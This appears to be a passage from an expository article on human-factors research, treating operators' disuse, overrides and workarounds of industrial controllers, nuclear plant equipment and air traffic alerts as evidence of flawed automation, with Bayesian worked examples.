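# Disuse, overrides and workarounds by skilled workers as evidence of misaligned automation

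## What disuse, overrides and workarounds are, and what they can show

Automation is any machine or software that does part of a job or advises on it, from a valve controller in a chemical plant to an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with limited supervision). Its operators are the skilled workers who use it, supervise it or take its advice. Some operators switch the system off, reverse its decisions, trick it, or quietly keep doing the work by hand. Such behaviour may point to a fault in the system, but it may also come from the operator's own prejudice or from something in the organisation, such as a dispute over pay, and these causes are hard to tell apart.

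A standard case comes from Shoshana Zuboff's study of workplaces that were introducing computers, including three paper mills. *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a Christian Science Monitor review of her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, describes pulp operators who had always checked the pulp at first hand and now had to watch a screen instead. Some operators in the mills rejected the automated controllers. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites this as a case where people trusted a machine too little and so undermined its potential benefits. That interpretation assumes the controllers ran the mill well, which the rejection alone does not establish, because operators may reject a controller whether or not it works well.

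### Four kinds of behaviour

*Disuse* means not using available automation. *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) describes a bank that installed a system to do routine credit calculations for its analysts. Six months later, none of the department's twenty analysts had used it.

An *override* is a single decision to reject, reverse or change what the automation did or recommended. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which students looked at a photograph of terrain for about three-quarters of a second and then saw the verdict of a program that searched it for a camouflaged soldier. A student who answered "present" after the program displayed "absent" overrode it.

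A *workaround* is an unofficial way of getting the job done that bypasses or tricks the system. Zuboff's 1981 paper describes bill collectors at a discount store chain whose system kept sending accounts to their screens, however many they finished. The collectors began entering work they had not done, and their managers saw high productivity figures that did not match monthly revenues.

*Abandonment* is the lasting withdrawal of a system from use, by its operators or by the organisation. For example, a manufacturer abandons its assembly robots when it removes them and gives the work back to mechanics.

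The four overlap (enough overrides amount to disuse), but they leave different evidence. An override applies to a particular case, so an investigator can check how that case turned out. The bank's analysts left no comparable evidence, because nobody ran the calculations that the system would have made.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Most of the vocabulary comes from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley, who used four terms to describe how people deal with automation. *Use* is when operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it, and they name false alarms as a common cause. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate functions without properly considering the effect on human performance, so that the operator is left with whatever has not been automated.

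In much of this literature, "disuse" implies that the operator made a mistake. Dzindolet and colleagues, for instance, use the word for a failure to rely on an aid when relying on it would have helped. Under that definition, we can't call something disuse until we know whether the system is good, which is a problem when that is the question we are trying to answer. The neutral sense given above avoids this problem.

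Parasuraman and Riley point out that abuse can promote disuse. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already described how such jobs come about. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates everything he can and leaves them the tasks he could not think how to automate, often with little support. She also knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

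Bainbridge connects this with skill rather than with a bad controller. An operator who only monitors loses the ability to take over but remains responsible for doing so when something goes wrong, and the job is boring. One of her suggestions is a short period of hands-on control in each shift. Perhaps the night shift was getting the practice that the job's designers had failed to provide. If so, the fault lay in the division of labour between operator and machine, and an engineer who tested only the controller would have missed it.

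### Trust that matches the system

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. They emphasize *calibration*, which is how well trust matches the system's real capability. Trusting a system more than its capability warrants is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trusting it less is distrust, which leads to disuse. Low trust in a poor system is therefore well calibrated, and training that raised it would do harm.

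They add two finer measures. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's level of capability. *Specificity* is how closely trust follows particular functions of the system, or changes in its capability from one moment to the next. Specificity is more useful for interpreting disuse. If an operator leaves a controller on during steady running but switches it off whenever the raw material changes, an investigator can test whether the controller performs worse during those changes. The investigator has much less to test if the operator never switches the controller on.

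Disuse does not prove distrust. Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, because operators who trust a system may still lack the time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. They also hold that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not. The laboratory work on trust they cite includes a 1996 study by Muir and Moray with a simulated process plant. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat that study, in 2021, which failed. One failed replication does not disprove the general claim, but it is a reason not to infer attitudes directly from behaviour.

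### Three kinds of mismatch

Misaligned automation has a goal, information or way of working that departs from what the job requires. It contrasts with human-centred automation, which the National Academies, using a 1991 definition by Billings, describe as working cooperatively with its operators toward stated objectives. However, automation can meet that definition and still be misaligned if the stated objectives are wrong.

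The bill collectors' system may have been designed for the wrong goal. It raised the volume of accounts and minimized telephone time per account, while the company wanted its money back. One collector with more than ten years' experience told Zuboff that the skill was in getting to know the accounts and learning how to handle them. If he was right about how debts get paid, the system increased throughput at the expense of collection.

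A chemical factory provides the clearest example of missing information. In *Handling the unexpected*, Nilsson (1998) studied a Swedish plant with nine reactor systems, two of them fully automated and two partly, whose managers meant to automate the rest. Laboratory staff wrote the process instructions from trials of a few litres, but the factory ran volumes often a thousand times larger, and experienced operators often found flaws in the instructions. The cooling water came from a creek, so its temperature varied with the season, and the amount available depended on which other reactors were running. Operators considered all this before starting a batch. On hot days they might also prepare a reserve of vacuum so that they could lower the reactor's pressure quickly, a precaution the instructions did not include.

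A controller built from those instructions alone would have no information about the creek. *Private information* means facts about a case that the operator has and the automation lacks. An override based on it can be correct even when the automation processed its own inputs correctly.

Automation can also fit the work poorly even when its goal and information are fine. Bainbridge reports a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aid than without it, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload.

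Operators may not know which kind of mismatch they have met. Lee and See distinguish three bases of trust: performance (what the automation does), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). People can infer one from another, so an operator who has watched a controller perform badly may draw conclusions, possibly wrong, about its algorithm or its designers' intentions. For example, an operator might complain that "it only cares about output" when the system's goal is sound but a sensor is broken.

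### Explanations that leave the system blameless

Operators also reject systems that have none of these faults. In a second set of experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students judged 200 slides, seeing the program's verdict on each only after giving their own. They then chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the program's on ten randomly chosen trials, at fifty cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Of the students who were told that the program did far better, 81% still chose their own answers. This resembles what later researchers call algorithm aversion, which is choosing human judgment over an algorithm that performs better.

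Lack of skill is another possible explanation for disuse. Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* quotes the observation in Zuboff's book that operators felt "a blunt mistrust of the electronic data". One worker explained that learning to trust the technology meant first knowing what each number on the screen meant. People who cannot yet read a display have a reason to avoid it even when it is accurate.

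This reason should fade with practice. According to Nilsson, Perby, who also studied automation in pulp production, objected to Zuboff that the difficulty in developing new skills is confined to the period just after automation. Disuse in the third month is therefore weaker evidence against a system than disuse in the third year. However, Perby found that workers had lasting difficulty telling a real disturbance in the process from a false reading caused by faulty hardware.

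Workers may also reject a system out of self-interest, including fear for their jobs or standing. At one plant in Zuboff's book, workers argued that their wages should rise with their responsibilities, and some responded to the dispute by ignoring the data. Her 1981 paper describes managers and professionals who disliked the low status of typing at a terminal, or feared their contribution would come to seem dispensable.

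Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish more finely between the ways operators can go wrong. Operators may fail to recognise that they can choose between automated and manual means, misjudge how well each would work, or knowingly pick the worse one. The pay dispute could fit the last category, at least if "worse" means worse for the plant. The scheme covers only inappropriate decisions, so it leaves out operators who compare the two options and correctly prefer manual control.

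The system may still be at fault when a worker has any of these motives, and a single remark can contain both. One of the bank analysts asked why he should let the machine do his thinking for him, which sounds like wounded pride. But he had also said, "I know the firm and the problem", a claim to private information that somebody could have checked against his past credit decisions. Zuboff warns that managers often dismiss such behaviour as "resistance to change" when it may be employees' only way of responding to the substance of the change.

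### How much a pattern of overrides proves

Since a sound system and a misaligned one can both provoke the same behaviour, the behaviour can only shift a probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the shift. Let $M$ stand for "the system is misaligned", $S$ for "the system is sound" and $D$ for "operators show this pattern of overrides". Then

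$$P(M \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(D \mid M)\,P(M) + P(D \mid S)\,P(S)}$$

The left side is the probability of misalignment once the pattern has appeared. $P(M)$ is the probability before it appeared, and $P(D \mid M)$ and $P(D \mid S)$ are the rates at which misaligned and sound systems produce the pattern.

In a hypothetical set of 100 systems, 20 are misaligned. The pattern appears in 60% of the misaligned systems (12 of 20) and 15% of the sound ones (12 of 80). Half of the 24 systems with the pattern are therefore misaligned, so seeing it raises the probability of misalignment from 20% to 50%. That is enough to justify an investigation, but far from enough to conclude that the system is misaligned.

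When misaligned systems are in the minority, the strength of the evidence depends mostly on how rarely sound systems produce the pattern. If every misaligned system produced it, instead of 60% of them, the probability of misalignment would rise from 50% to only about 63%. If instead sound systems produced it 5% of the time rather than 15%, the probability would be 75%. If sound systems produced it as often as misaligned ones, the probability would stay at 20% and the overrides would provide no evidence either way.

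If operators rejected sound systems as often as the students in the coupon experiment did, 81% of the time, a rejection would be weak evidence of misalignment. Even if they also rejected every misaligned system, a rejection would raise the probability that a system is misaligned only from 20% to about 24%. Students with cafeteria coupons at stake are a poor guide to process operators, and it isn't clear whether operators would reject sound systems more or less often. Skilled workers know more about the task, but they also have more pride and pay at stake.

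A large number of objectors doesn't settle the matter either. Two independent signs, each four times as likely if the system is misaligned as if it is sound, would raise the probability of misalignment in the example from 20% to 80%. The twenty bank analysts did not provide twenty independent signs, because they worked in one department and had the same professional standing to protect. Lee and See also note that reputation and gossip shape trust before a person has direct experience of a system. An investigator could learn more from a few overrides if they came from experienced operators with no quarrel over pay and clustered on the days when the cooling water was warm.

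## Measuring how often automation is switched off or bypassed

An investigator needs a record of when overrides happen to find out whether they cluster on warm days. Refineries, chemical plants and paper mills have had such records for more than twenty years, because their control systems store the state of each automatic controller. Engineers there treat a controller that operators leave switched off as probably faulty. US nuclear inspectors take a similar view when operators do by hand what the equipment should do automatically.

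### Control loops and the service factor

The basic piece of automation in these plants is the *control loop*. A sensor measures a quantity, such as the temperature in a tank, and the operator chooses its target value (the *setpoint*). A controller compares the two and moves a valve to bring the measured value closer to the setpoint. In manual mode, the operator sets the valve opening directly and the controller has no effect.

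A site typically has between 500 and 5,000 of these controllers, according to Desborough and Miller in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*. Both worked for Honeywell, which sells control systems. They estimate that a typical control engineer looks after 200 to 400 controllers and often examines one only after an operator complains. Engineers therefore need a quick way to decide which controllers to examine first.

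AIChE's *Troubleshooting Process Control Problems* (2020), a guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, begins with the loops that operators keep in manual, on the grounds that operators quickly lose patience with controllers that do not work well. The engineer exports some data, say one reading a minute for a week, from the plant's *historian*, the database that stores its measurements. Each reading gets a value $u_t$ of 1 if the controller was in use at that moment and 0 if it was not. The *service factor* is the average of the $N$ values:

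$$\text{service factor} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} u_t$$

AIChE rates a service factor above 90% as good and one below 50% as poor. It calls anything in between "non-optimal", which may mean that particular disturbances are upsetting the controller.

A week of one-minute data has 10,080 readings. If the controller was in manual for 4,032 of them, it was in use for the other 6,048, and its service factor is 6,048 / 10,080, or 60%.

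The mode shown on the operator's screen is not always enough to decide whether a minute scores 1 or 0. Some controllers send a setpoint to a second controller instead of moving a valve themselves. If an operator puts the second controller in manual, the first can still display "automatic" although its output no longer has any effect. AIChE scores minutes spent in this state as 0.

The average also doesn't show how the manual time was distributed. The 4,032 minutes could be one unbroken stretch of nearly three days, perhaps because a sensor failed, or 96 spells of 42 minutes each, which would suggest that the controller handles some recurring operation poorly. AIChE mentions ethylene plants, where operators commonly take loops out of automatic while they swap cracking heaters or switch dryers. An engineer can test a controller under those conditions, but can't tell from the 60% figure alone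 which conditions to test.

Operators can also override a controller without taking it out of automatic mode. If a tank's temperature recovers too slowly after a disturbance, an operator may move the setpoint past the value he wants to make the controller respond more strongly. The service factor stays at 100%. To catch this, AIChE measures how much each setpoint varies relative to the controller's range.

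Another statistic measures how closely a loop holds its setpoint. The engineer subtracts the measurement from the setpoint at each reading, takes the standard deviation of the differences and divides it by the controller's range. If the range is 100°F and the standard deviation is 5°F, the result is 5%. The loops with the highest values need attention first. Calculating this separately for automatic and manual minutes would give a rough comparison of controller and operator, but it would be unfair to the operator if he took over only when the process was already disturbed.

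AIChE also advises engineers to talk to operators from several shifts, because shifts can handle the same problem differently. Suppose one of three shifts always runs a loop in manual and the other two never do. The loop's service factor would be 67%, but an engineer who asked only those two shifts might conclude that nobody had a problem with the loop.

Some of the faults that AIChE expects engineers to find leave operators little choice but to run the loop in manual. If someone has configured a controller to open a valve when it should close it, the loop usually becomes unstable within minutes of being switched on. Other faults are less serious. For example, one choice of control equation makes a loop respond sluggishly when the operator changes the setpoint, and some operators consider that reason enough to stay in manual. An engineer who sees only a low service factor can't tell which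 kind of fault is behind it.

### How many controllers operators leave off

Desborough and Miller's count is the largest of this kind from the period. At the end of the 1990s, Honeywell collected data on 26,000 controllers across the continuous process industries. An algorithm rated the performance of 16% as excellent, 16% as acceptable, 22% as fair and 10% as poor. The remaining 36% were "open loop", meaning that the controller was in manual or its output was stuck at a limit for more than 30% of the data.

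That 36% includes controllers that operators had not rejected. A controller whose valve is already fully open is still on but has nothing left to adjust, and the operator may have had no part in that. Other loops were meant to be off, such as a controller for a bypass flow that the plant uses only during startup. But Desborough and Miller add that many of the controllers in manual were obsolete, or that operators could not run them in automatic because of an operating problem. Elsewhere they put the open-loop share at "almost thirty percent" and attribute it to operators intervening. The share of disuse was probably below 36%, but they do not report it separately.

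In the survey, only half of the controllers that operators left on (the 64% that were not open loop) performed acceptably or better. Operators evidently tolerate much mediocre control, so a controller in constant use may still perform poorly.

AIChE uses the service factor to find faulty loops, but Desborough and Miller list it among the measures of whether the operator is using the controller effectively. They complain that interventions often make a plant easier to run but move it away from its economic optimum. The service factor alone does not show which interpretation is right.

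Newer figures are lower. Nash (2020), in *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights*, reports that across 116 plants, 14% of controllers spent most of their time outside their designated normal mode and another 5% were occasionally outside it. He compares this with a 1993 estimate by David Ender, the president of another control company, that operators ran more than 30% of controllers in manual. Nash attributes the decline to sturdier control systems and better diagnostic tools, among other things.

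Some of that improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Ender based his estimate on his company's own projects, while Nash runs a company that sells loop-monitoring software and drew his sample from its customers. Plants that pay for monitoring have the means and the motive to repair their loops. The share of loops in manual can be much higher before monitoring begins. *Why control loop optimization is more important than ever*, in Chemical Engineering, describes a plant whose first monitoring reports showed more than 40% of loops in manual. In *The current state of control loop performance monitoring*, Bauer, Horch and colleagues (2016) surveyed users about which methods work in industry and which faults are most frequent, and they note that organisational problems and poor access to data can compromise the use of monitoring.

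The definitions also differ. The loop in the example, which had a service factor of 60% because it was in manual for 40% of the week, would be "non-optimal" to AIChE and "open loop" to Desborough and Miller. Nash would leave it out of his 14%, because it was in its normal mode most of the time. His definition has the advantage of excluding the startup bypass, whose normal mode is off. But a plant could remove a troublesome loop from the count without repairing it, by designating manual as its normal mode.

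### Controllers that are on but can do nothing

Many plants run a second layer of automation above the ordinary loops, usually *model predictive control*. The controller uses a mathematical model of the process to predict many variables at once, then adjusts the setpoints of the loops below to run the plant as profitably as possible within limits that operators can change.

This gives operators a way to disable the controller without switching it off. Suppose the controller is normally allowed to move a steam flow anywhere between 40 and 60 tonnes an hour, and an operator narrows the limits to 50 and 50.2. The controller still displays "on" and its service factor is still 100%, but it has lost 99% of its range. Engineers call this *clamping*. Desborough and Miller write that as many as 30% of these advanced controllers were inoperative and that operators had clamped a similar number until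 they had no effect. At a plant where both figures held, counting only the controllers that were off would miss about half of the disuse.

*Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, by Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, draws on earlier work by Guerlain and colleagues to explain how clamping that often starts for a good reason can become permanent. Someone tightens a limit because an instrument is faulty or local conditions are unusual. Conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then people may have forgotten to restore the limit. At the Burnaby Refinery in Canada, one model predictive controller handles more than a hundred variables, each with an upper and a lower limit, so a forgotten clamp is easy to miss.

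Each wrongly clamped variable can leave the controller with one fewer variable to adjust. It then has to keep the plant within its limits by other means, and may cut the feed rate, which reduces production. An operator who sees the feed fall for no obvious reason may well blame the controller. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, warn that operators may switch an advanced controller off, possibly for the rest of the shift, whenever they do not understand its actions. A clamp that one shift applied for good reason could thus lead a later shift to switch the controller off.

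Operators can also misread a controller that is working correctly. Forbes and colleagues give the example of a paper machine with two moisture targets and two steam supplies for drying. When one steam supply reaches its limit, the advanced controller lets the first moisture reading fall below its target to bring the second closer to its own. To an operator used to separate loops, this looks like an overreaction. In the experience of the co-authors from Saudi Aramco, which runs more than 100 such controllers, use is clearly better where operators have had basic training and communicate well with engineers. They take this as evidence that understanding matters. It probably does, but good communication also helps engineers learn of real faults and repair them sooner.

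A case from BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland points to the system rather than the operators. Desborough and Miller recount that after the refinery changed its feed and product mix in 1998, temperatures in one reactor began to oscillate. As a result, the advanced controller was often fully constrained, and a program for maximizing the feed could not run safely. An assessment found four badly tuned loops in the control layer below. Engineers retuned them, updated a few of the controller's models and revised some temperature limits. The feed maximizer could then run, and throughput rose. The case shows that faults elsewhere in the plant can leave a controller no room to act, whatever the operators think of it. Because the engineers changed several things at once, it is unclear which repair mattered most.

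An engineer has to log the limits as well as the mode to detect clamping. According to Forbes and colleagues, front-line engineers typically check, every day to every week, service factors and how often variables sit at a limit (saturation). Comparing each limit with its usual value and noting when someone last changed it would help distinguish a recent decision from a forgotten one.

### Workarounds in nuclear plants

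In *Operator Workarounds* (2002), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a workaround as any action operators take to compensate for a defect, or a departure from requirements, that makes the plant's equipment harder to run. Managers may know about such an action and approve of it, unlike the false entries of Zuboff's bill collectors. Because a workaround by this definition means that something is wrong with the plant, NRC inspectors can go straight to asking how much the problem matters and when the plant will repair it.

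NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2014) explains that too many workarounds, or ones that require complex actions, make operators less effective when conditions change suddenly and give them more chances to make mistakes. In an accident, starting one pump by hand may be tolerable, but doing so while also compensating for three other defects may take longer than the plant's safety analysis allows. For this reason, the 2002 procedure had inspectors review the cumulative effect of workarounds twice a year.

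That procedure also describes how workarounds can disappear from the records. A plant may adopt a workaround as the long-term fix for a defect, write it into its procedures and stop tracking it as a workaround. The number of workarounds then falls although operators still do the same extra work, much as a plant's figures would improve if it redesignated a loop's normal mode.

In December 2016, NRC dropped its requirement to inspect at least one workaround a year, and the current rules give inspectors more discretion. The latest version of Inspection Procedure 71152, NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), took effect on September 1, 2026. It includes workarounds among the issues that inspectors may choose to examine, along with temporary logs, standing orders and work requests for long-standing problems. Inspectors also carry out a trend review every six months that can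 cover workarounds. A companion procedure, NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026), states that plants should promptly resolve any measure that substitutes manual actions for automatic ones.

NRC has also shortened the team inspection in which specialists evaluate how well a plant finds and corrects its problems. Under NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2023), a team spent about 250 hours on this every two years. It now spends 64 to 81 hours every three years. To partly compensate, NRC has raised the minimum number of individual issues that inspectors follow up each year from four to seven.

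When a group at a plant has identified no problems, NRC inspectors consider whether the group's threshold for reporting is too high. People may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, because a report would add to a heavy workload, or because nobody fixed the last problem they reported. One suggested interview question is whether staff would deal with a problem informally instead of through the official program. An engineer could ask a crew with no recorded overrides the same question.

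### What a log needs to contain

A count of overrides or a service factor supports very few conclusions on its own. To tell whether the operators or the automation were at fault, an investigator needs at least five things.

| Record | Example for a control loop | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | Minutes when the controller should have been in use | Turning a count into a rate |
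| Operator | Crew, or a code for each person | Separating one person's habit from a widely shared judgment |
| Context | Product, production rate, weather, alarms, recent changes to settings | Finding the conditions in which overrides cluster |
| Action taken instead | The valve opening or setpoint that the operator chose | Comparing the operator's decision with the controller's |
| Outcome | Temperature, quality and energy use afterwards | Judging which decision was better |

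The number of opportunities is the easiest item to forget. Thirty overrides is a rate of 75% if the system made 40 recommendations, but 1% if it made 3,000. For a controller, opportunities exclude any time when there was nothing to control. If the plant was shut down for 2,016 of the 4,032 manual minutes in the earlier example, only 8,064 minutes should count, and the service factor rises from 60% to 75%.

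Mode data can be misleading without context, as a scenario in Desborough and Miller's paper illustrates. A plant runs at maximum throughput at night, when the cooling water is colder, and an operator changes a controller's settings to suit. Nobody tells the day shift, which is trying to save energy. The day operator gets repeated alarms from the controller, puts it in manual and adjusts it by hand for the rest of the shift, which wastes some energy. An engineer looking only at the mode data would see that the day operator would not use a controller the night shift had used without difficulty, but would not see the changed settings and missing handover that explain why.

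Plants already store much of the data the table lists. According to *Sample-Efficient Counterfactual Tuning for Compressor Pressure Control* (2025), a historian typically holds the measurement, setpoint, controller output and mode, but often not the controller's numerical settings. The night operator changed those settings. Desborough and Miller note that the control system's event log captures most alarms, interventions and configuration changes, so an engineer may be able to reconstruct the sequence by combining the log with the historian data. Neither source is likely to explain why an operator acted, so there is reason to ask him soon afterwards.

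Recording who made each override can change how people behave. One criterion Desborough and Miller cite for a good metric is that it gives people little incentive to game it. If managers rank operators by service factor, operators can easily score 100% by clamping, just as an employee whose manager counts uses of an AI tool can run it and ignore the result. Recording codes instead of names would reduce that pressure while still showing whether the overrides came from one person or many. Some workarounds, such as defeating a machine's guard, may leave no trace in any log, and an investigator will learn of them only by watching the work or talking to the workers.

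## Ignored alerts: false alarms in air traffic control and cockpits

Some automation only warns operators and leaves the action to them, so they can disuse it without turning it off, by ignoring its warnings. Air traffic controllers take no action on many of the alerts they receive. They are often right not to, because when a danger is rare, most alarms are false even if the detector is accurate.

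### Why an accurate alarm is usually wrong

A *conflict alert* warns a controller that two aircraft are about to come closer together than the rules allow, which is called a loss of separation. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) sorts the possible outcomes into four types: a hit (an alert when a conflict is coming), a miss (no alert when a conflict is coming), a false alarm (an alert when no conflict is coming) and a correct rejection (no alert when no conflict is coming).

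Three rates determine how many alerts are true. The *hit rate* $h$ is the share of dangerous situations in which the alarm activates. The *false alarm rate* $f$ is the share of safe situations in which it activates. The *base rate* $b$ is the share of all situations that are dangerous. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{h\,b}{h\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose 1 situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and the alarm has a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 situations, 100 are dangerous, and the alarm catches 99 of them. It also goes off in 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are true.

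As with patterns of overrides, the result depends mostly on the false positives. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of true alarms to about 50%, and so would raising the base rate to 1 in 100. Designers can raise the base rate by changing what the alarm is meant to detect. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite a 2003 review of car collision warnings in which Zabyshny and Ragland argue for defining the dangerous event more broadly. In air traffic control, that means warning of lost separation, which is much more common than a collision.

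Many studies use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of alarms that are false. In the example above, that share is 91%, although the false alarm rate as defined here is 1%.

Designers could also make the alarm wait for stronger evidence, but then it would miss more conflicts. They set the threshold low because a miss can kill hundreds of people, while a false alarm takes a moment's attention. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires better information. A conflict alert system typically projects each aircraft's position forward for a set time and raises an alert if the projected distance between two aircraft falls below the minimum. Allendoerfer and colleagues give the example of two aircraft heading towards the same point from opposite directions, one of which is due to turn in 12 seconds. If the system has no access to the flight plan, it raises an alert for a conflict that will never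 happen. A controller who knows about the turn can correctly ignore the alert.

A shorter look-ahead time would prevent that false alarm but leave less time to deal with real conflicts. The controller has to notice the alert, read the altitudes, choose an instruction and give it. The pilot then has to acknowledge it and manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes time to respond. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that all this takes at least 20 seconds.

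### Compliance and reliance

After many false alarms, an operator may respond more slowly to a true one or not at all. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*. To study it, the researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished *compliance*, which is acting on an alarm when it sounds, from *reliance*, which is trusting that nothing is wrong while it is silent and so attending to other work. False alarms should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance.

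A controller or pilot who dismisses nearly every alert might still rely on the system to catch anything they overlook. A count of ignored alerts therefore measures only their compliance with alerts, not their reliance on the system.

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe tested these predictions in two experiments on student pilots, with twelve students in the first. The students used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, as a stand-in for flying the aircraft. They also watched a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. An alert helped them but misjudged 20 of the 80 aircraft in each run. In the first experiment, the standard on-off version of the alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses. In the second, it had a lower threshold and made 16 false alarms and 4 misses.

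When there were more false alarms, the students complied less but did better at the joystick task and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that designers are somewhat justified in accepting extra false alarms, because misses appear to be harmful. The comparison is between two experiments, so it is weaker than one within a single experiment.

The high base rate of conflicts also limits how far the result applies to real traffic. In the laboratory, 46 of the 80 aircraft were on a conflicting path, so even the low-threshold alert was right 42 times out of 58, or 72% of the time. With the same hit rate and false alarm rate but one danger per 1,000 situations, about 0.2% of its alerts would be true, a far lower share than the students experienced.

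Later experiments complicated Meyer's distinction. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, write that early work by Bliss fitted the predictions, with false alarms reducing compliance and misses reducing reliance. But they cite several studies, including one by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in 2007, as showing that both kinds of error affect both kinds of behaviour. If so, false alarms can also make an operator less willing to trust that all is well when the alarm is silent, and he may go back to checking everything himself.

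Distrust of one alarm can also spread to others. Ruskin and colleagues describe experiments in which people used up to eight automated aids at once. When one aid made errors, people soon began to lose trust in the others, which still worked perfectly. An investigator who finds that operators ignore an alarm should therefore also check the alarms around it.

### How controllers respond to alerts

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, had reason to worry about ignored alerts. In a letter to the FAA, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, expressed serious concern about whether controllers detected and responded to imminent hazards (NTSB, 2006). It cited a midair collision and ten accidents in which aircraft had apparently flown into the ground while under the pilots' control.

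Allendoerfer and colleagues did their analysis for the FAA partly in response. They matched computer records of alerts with voice recordings to find out what controllers said to pilots and when. They examined conflict alerts and low-altitude warnings from en route centres, which mostly handle cruising traffic, and terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports.

| Alert | Alerts examined | Controller responded | Estimated unnecessary or redundant |
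|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, en route | 231 | 38% | up to 87% |
| Conflict, terminal | 376 | 56% | up to 81% |
| Low altitude, en route | 46 | 9% | up to 97% |
| Low altitude, terminal | 132 | 39% | up to 87% |

The last column includes alerts that came too late to be useful. Controllers did not respond to about 62 of every 100 en route conflict alerts. They responded to the other 38, but in 67% of those cases, or about 25, they had acted before the alert, which brings the total to 87. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), a shorter paper on the same data, calls only the 62% unnecessary.

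Many of the ignored alerts involved flights whose movements controllers had agreed in advance. Military aircraft, training flights and others with a special status made up 52% of the aircraft in en route conflict alerts. Two military jets flying in formation may set off an alert for much of their flight, even though controllers don't need to separate them.

The 87% is probably too high as an estimate of useless alerts. An alert may make a controller look at two aircraft he had not noticed, even if he then decides they will pass safely. The recordings contain only what controllers said, so they can't show what controllers noticed. Allendoerfer and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an alert that is a nuisance to one controller may be a necessary warning to another.

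They also compare their figures with research suggesting that people do better without an alert whose reliability is below 70%. This comparison mixes two measures. The alert in Wickens and Colcombe's experiment was "75% reliable" because it classified 60 of 80 aircraft correctly, including those for which it correctly stayed silent. By that measure, the alarm in the 1-in-1,000 example is 99% reliable, even though 91% of its alarms are false.

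None of the 2,053 alerts in the FAA's wider sample led to an operational error (a loss of separation for which air traffic control is responsible), so controllers who ignored an alert were either right or lucky. But a sample of that size could contain no errors even if 1 alert in 700 led to one, and the accidents that worried the NTSB were rarer than that.

### Looking for the cry-wolf effect in radar data

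Controllers may ignore hundreds of false alerts and still respond to the true ones. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect in radar records from five US facilities. For each of 497 conflict alerts, Wickens, Rice and colleagues determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path in response, how long that took and whether the aircraft lost separation. These figures come from the conference version, and those in the journal version differ slightly.

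Of the alerts, 47% were false, and the proportion varied between facilities. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not respond to true ones less often or more slowly, which suggests that they had not learned to ignore alerts. They also had no more losses of separation. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers had often acted before the alert. Controllers watch the traffic itself, so they had less need to rely on the alert, and distrusting it would have done little harm.

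This is good evidence against a large cry-wolf effect at those facilities, but five is a small sample. If controllers at all five responded less than they would have to a better system, the comparison would not show it. Radar is also an incomplete record of what controllers do. In the FAA's voice recordings, controllers gave a traffic advisory, which tells a pilot about another aircraft nearby, to 91% of the aircraft that received a response to a conflict alert. They instructed only about a third to change their flight. If a pilot stays on the same path after an advisory, radar shows no response.

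The 47% is well below the FAA's estimate of up to 87%, but the two figures measure different things. An alert can correctly predict a loss of separation and still be redundant because the controller is already dealing with it.

### When nearly every alert is false

Diack, Blundell and Li's 2024 study, *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, found far more false alerts in a part of West African airspace. Three experienced controllers reviewed all 315 short-term conflict alerts that the system had recorded over eleven months and judged 313 of them false. That is 99.4%, although the paper prints 99.9% in one place and 99.99% in others.

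The main fault was in how the system combined radar data with the positions that aircraft broadcast. When the two did not match, it displayed one aircraft as two and warned of a collision between them. This happened 229 times. Another 29 alerts involved two false positions and no real aircraft.

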